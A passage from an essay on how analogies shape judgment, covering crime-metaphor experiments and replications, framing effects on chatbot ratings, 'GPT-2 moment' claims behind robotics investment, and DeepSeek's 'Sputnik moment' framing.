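The psychologist Thomas Gilovich ran such an experiment in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). He told political science students about an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive dictatorship threatened a small democracy, and asked what the United States should do. Some versions recalled the Second World War through details such as refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in "Winston Churchill Hall". Others recalled the Vietnam War, with refugees in small boats and a briefing in "Dean Rusk Hall", named after the secretary of state during much of that war.

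Students who read the Second World War details recommended more forceful intervention than the other group, although the details had no bearing on the decision. But the two groups didn't differ in how similar they thought the crisis was to either war. A robot company with former OpenAI staff and a viral demonstration may benefit from the same kind of association, even if nobody mentions GPT-2. If someone openly says that robotics is at its GPT-2 stage, listeners can at least dispute the claim.

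### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on metaphor concern crime. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an imaginary city. Every student saw the same statistics, but half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting the city. Asked what the city should do, 74% of the "beast" group proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of the "virus" group. The rest proposed social reform. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as an influence on their answer.

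Two further experiments suggested how this works. In one, people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a neutral report, and the word made no difference. In the other, the metaphor came in the report's last sentence, and it made no difference there either. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor shapes how people interpret what they read after it. If so, "GPT-2 moment" should have more effect in a headline than at the end of an article.

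Other researchers then failed to find the effect. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reports four experiments that added a version calling crime just a problem. The metaphor made no difference in any of them, including the largest, which had 1,026 participants. In the two experiments that asked for opinions beforehand, reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read.

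In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that people had rated one of the possible answers, neighbourhood watch programmes, as slightly closer to enforcement than to reform in 2011, but closer to reform in 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, the effect reappeared at about five percentage points. They then ran a new test without that answer.

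| Experiment | People who read either metaphor | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 2011 | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| Version with a one-word metaphor, 2011 | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| Largest experiment by Steen and colleagues, 2014 | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| Part of the 2014 data plus new data, with the watch programmes as reform | 876 | 34% | 30% |
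| New test with two possible answers, 2015 | 521 | 61% | 53% |

The new classification had independent support because a separate group of people provided the ratings. But the researchers adopted it after seeing a null result, and under the old classification, the combined data showed a slight effect in the opposite direction. The test with two answers is better evidence. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that metaphors made more difference than party allegiance, but in the 2015 test, the metaphor moved people by about 8 points, while Republicans and Democrats differed by 22.

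Christmann and Göhring's (2016) *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* also had a mixed result. It found the effect among 115 students and graduates, but only after excluding the quarter of answers that gave equal weight to reform and enforcement. Metaphors probably influence such judgments a little, but much less than the first experiment suggested.

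### Experiments on AI

Comparisons can change how people rate an AI system, though not always in the way marketers would want. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 140 Americans planned a trip with what they thought was a chatbot. The answers were actually typed by a person who didn't know how the researchers had described the bot to each user. Some users had read that it was modelled on a trained professional or a shrewd executive, others on a toddler or an inexperienced teenager, and a control group got no comparison.

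| Average rating out of 5 | Toddler or teenager | Professional or executive |
|---|---|---|
| Expected ease of use, before the chat | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Ease of use, after the chat | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Willingness to keep using it | 4.3 | 3.4 |

In a second experiment with 120 people and five descriptions, willingness to keep using the bot fell steadily as the description became more flattering. In a third, people who hadn't used the bot were more eager to try it when the description sounded competent, so a flattering comparison attracts users and then disappoints them.

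For a robot maker, "ChatGPT moment" is a flattering description and "GPT-1" is a modest one. The modest description helps only if the product exceeds it. Khadpe and colleagues' "toddler" had the abilities of an adult, and a robot that really behaved like a toddler might not be rated any better for having been described as one. The ratings also followed a single short chat, which is very different from using a robot in a warehouse for a year.

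Human-like wording seems to matter less. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 815 people in the United States. Most read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, written either in ordinary technical language or in wording that gave the systems human traits, such as the phrase "how they think". On 12 of 13 measures, the evidence favoured no difference between the two wordings. A separate group of 97 read warnings about AI catastrophes, which left them with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. One passage compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons, but the experiment can't separate the effect of that comparison from the effect of the rest of the warning.

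A stage claim also implies a date, and one experiment tested how dates affect people. In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told groups of American adults that AI able to replace many workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the 2,440 participants became slightly more worried about losing jobs, but their views on retraining or a universal basic income hardly changed. UC Merced gives conflicting accounts of which date worried people most, reporting both that shorter timelines made them slightly more anxious and that only 2060 raised worry significantly, perhaps because it was easier to believe.

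Politicians may respond differently from the public. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested messages about AI on American state legislators and found that stories about its social effects were as persuasive as expert information (LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024)). Such stories are not historical analogies, but both are quicker to take in than a technical report.

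There appears to be no published experiment on "GPT-2 moment" or any other stage claim. One would be easy to design. Researchers could show everyone the same robot video and success rates, tell some people that robots are at GPT-2, tell others that they are where driverless cars were in 2007, and ask everyone when robots will be common in homes. The difficulty is the number of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups, each group needs about

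n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

people, where p is the average share who give a certain answer. If about half give it, detecting a 5-point difference takes roughly 1,570 people per group. An 18-point difference like the one in the first crime experiment takes about 110. None of the crime experiments had 1,570 readers per metaphor, which helps explain why they disagree.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

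Each of these experiments tested individuals reading one text. An expectation may have more effect when many people share it and know that others do. In the 1990s the Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described how a promise about a technology can turn into a requirement. Researchers or companies promise that something will be possible. If funders accept the promise, they set aside money and staff for it. Those who take the money must then deliver, so the promise becomes a list of targets. Work on the targets produces new promises.

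"The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology", a 2006 review by Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente, developed this idea. It argues that expectations attract investment, justify projects and coordinate people who have never met. Moore's law is a common example. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and expected this to continue. Chipmakers later planned around a slower version of the trend, partly because each expected its rivals to keep up with it.

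This kind of expectation can partly fulfil itself. Robots lack training data, for example, and a company that believes they will progress as language models did has a reason to pay for more. Generalist adds 10,000 hours of data a week because people thought it would be worth having. But expecting something can't make it physically possible. Tesla had money, staff and a public target, and it still couldn't make its humanoids' hands work well enough.

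### The money in robotics

Activant Capital, itself an investor, writes in *Robots* (2026) that the case for general-purpose robots "rests heavily on an analogy to LLMs", or large language models. If the analogy holds, it argues, backing a leading robot-model company today is like backing OpenAI or Anthropic in 2020 or 2021. By its count, investors put $23.2 billion into robotics startups in 2025, about 4.5% of all venture capital that year. They had put in another $21.6 billion by early in the second quarter of 2026, roughly 10% of venture capital for the year to that point.

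Figure raised about $1 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $39 billion, or about $260 million for each of the roughly 150 robots it had shipped. FANUC, the largest maker of industrial robots, was worth about $36 billion at the time, with annual revenue of roughly $5.5 billion and more than a million robots installed. Investors were clearly paying for what they expected Figure to become.

Activant Capital also works out what would justify the price. If Figure lists its shares in 2028 or 2029 at 15 times its annual revenue, it will need revenue of

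$39 billion / 15 = $2.6 billion a year

At $1,000 a month per robot, that means renting out about 215,000 robots, nearly 40 times the number of humanoids Unitree sold in 2025. Figure has sped up its factory from one robot a day to one an hour. Even running day and night at that rate, the factory would make 8,760 a year and take more than 24 years to reach 215,000. To keep the promise, Figure now has to build and rent out robots far faster than it can today.

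None of this proves that the analogy caused the investment. Figure's valuation rose from $2.6 billion in February 2024 to $39 billion in September 2025, and Huang made his best-known remark about robots between those dates. But Figure also released a much better robot model in that period. Investors had made a lot of money from language models and wanted another opportunity, and American manufacturers had 380,000 unfilled jobs, which was a reason to back robots whatever investors thought of GPT-2. Investment may also encourage the analogy, since a founder who has just raised a billion dollars has a good reason to compare the company to OpenAI.

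Internal memos that investors wrote before they decided would be better evidence. The analogy mattered if the memos based sales forecasts on the growth of language models, but it probably didn't if they relied on customer orders and test results.

Investors can also overpay when an analogy is correct. Activant Capital reports that Physical Intelligence, which had no revenue, was valued at $11 billion as the "Android" of robots, meaning software that many manufacturers could use. Google bought Android, which also had no revenue, for $50 million in 2005. Physical Intelligence could become as successful as Android and still be a much worse investment, because its backers invested at a valuation 220 times as high.

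### DeepSeek's "Sputnik moment"

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that came close to the best American ones. Six days later the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". The Soviet Union had alarmed many Americans in October 1957 by launching Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Like "GPT-2 moment", the phrase compares the present to a famous event and suggests what comes next, in this case a national effort to catch up.

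Others soon used DeepSeek to support very different policies. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, repeated the comparison and warned against falling behind China. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill to cut American AI off from China's. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that R1 was roughly in line with the existing trend in costs, and that the United States should tighten its limits on chip exports to China. In March OpenAI told the White House that the American lead was narrowing, and asked for protection from state AI laws and freedom to train on copyrighted material. Most of them had wanted similar policies before R1 came out.

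Investors at first drew the opposite conclusion to the one the Sputnik analogy suggests. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, because a cheap, good model seemed to mean that AI companies would need fewer chips. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, replied with another analogy, the Jevons paradox. In the 19th century the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal, and Nadella expected cheaper AI to increase demand in the same way. This was also the more convenient analogy for Microsoft, which sells AI services.

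The government's response only partly fits the Sputnik story. President Donald Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call, and in July his administration published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race", which called for fewer rules and faster construction of data centres. But Trump had announced the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project on 21 January and ordered the plan on 23 January, both before Andreessen's post on 26 January. The label can't have caused either decision, though it may have made them easier to defend. The administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China in April but reversed that decision in July.

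Within a year of Sputnik's launch, Congress created NASA and funded science education. In 2025 the administration instead asked Congress to cut the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research, by more than half. People who compared DeepSeek to Sputnik kept the idea of a race with a rival but mostly left out the public spending on science. DeepSeek also differed from Sputnik because Americans could download it and build on it the same day.

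Analogies have sometimes had more definite effects on policy. LawAI's *AI is Like…* collects 55 analogies for AI and describes cases in which the choice of analogy materially influenced internet policy. A court applying an old law to a new technology must compare the technology to something, so the comparison can decide the case, whereas Congress can fund data centres without an analogy.

### What speakers stand to gain

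*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang debuts new AI platform* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Rev Lebaredian, an Nvidia vice president, as saying that the company will benefit if a robotics market exists and therefore wants to give it a "jump start". The analyst Daniel Newman compares Nvidia to a seller of picks and shovels, who earns money even if the miners find no gold. If a claim about robots proved too optimistic, the companies that bought the chips and their investors would bear much of the cost.

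Doubters have interests too. Brooks and Goldberg are involved in companies that take a different approach to robots. An investor who calls startups overpriced may hope to buy shares for less, and a columnist can build an audience on scepticism as easily as on enthusiasm. People who warn of danger may also prefer analogies that make AI progress seem fast, because funders and politicians give more attention to urgent problems.

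A speaker's stake in a claim affects how much a listener can learn from hearing it, though it doesn't make the claim false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that robots are about to spread rapidly. A salesperson would announce a ChatGPT moment for robots 90% of the time if the spread were coming and 80% of the time if it weren't, so the announcement raises the listener's estimate only to about 22%. A rival who would lose business would make the same announcement 50% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second, so hearing it from the rival instead raises the estimate from 20% to about 71%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a statement against the speaker's interest is much stronger evidence than a sales pitch.

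People's confidence in a technology also depends on their distance from the work. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied missile guidance and described a "certainty trough". The engineers who built the systems knew their weaknesses, and opponents of the programme also doubted the systems. The most confident people were those in between, who were committed to the technology but didn't do the technical work. Executives and investors are often in that position in robotics. A company training robot models chose GPT-1 as its analogy and a chip supplier chose ChatGPT, which fits this pattern, although two cases prove little.

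### Analogies between experts

Analogies are still useful when the speaker and listener know the source equally well. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar sat in on molecular biology lab meetings in the 1990s and heard 3 to 15 analogies an hour. Scientists used them to explain odd results and plan the next test. Most compared one experiment or organism to a closely related one, and a colleague who knew the other organism could object at once.

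Two people who have trained language models can use "We're at GPT-1" as shorthand for saying that pretraining helps, that each new task still needs its own data, and that a larger model is probably worth trying. Spelling that out would take several minutes, and the listener can immediately ask about any part that doesn't fit.

The phrase causes trouble when it reaches people who know only that ChatGPT became famous. Headlines about Physical Intelligence and Gao Yang, for example, left out the stage each had named, and so lost the technical content that made the claim useful to experts.

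### Questions to put to a speaker

A listener who meets a stage claim in a talk or an interview can learn a lot from a few questions:

- What did you say about this field a year ago, and what changed your mind?
- Which other past technologies did you consider? Someone who prefers GPT-2 to driverless cars should be able to explain why.
- What result would make you name an earlier stage?
- Would the engineers who test the product choose the same stage?
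- What do you want me to do if I believe you? Buying one robot for a trial requires much less confidence than investing in the company or changing careers.
- What will it cost you if you are wrong?

A listener who has time for only one request can ask the speaker to repeat the forecast without the analogy. "Robots are at GPT-2, so they will be everywhere in four years" becomes "robots will be everywhere in four years", which includes no reason to believe it. Ruder's forecast about language research would still have had support, because he also had reasons that didn't depend on ImageNet.
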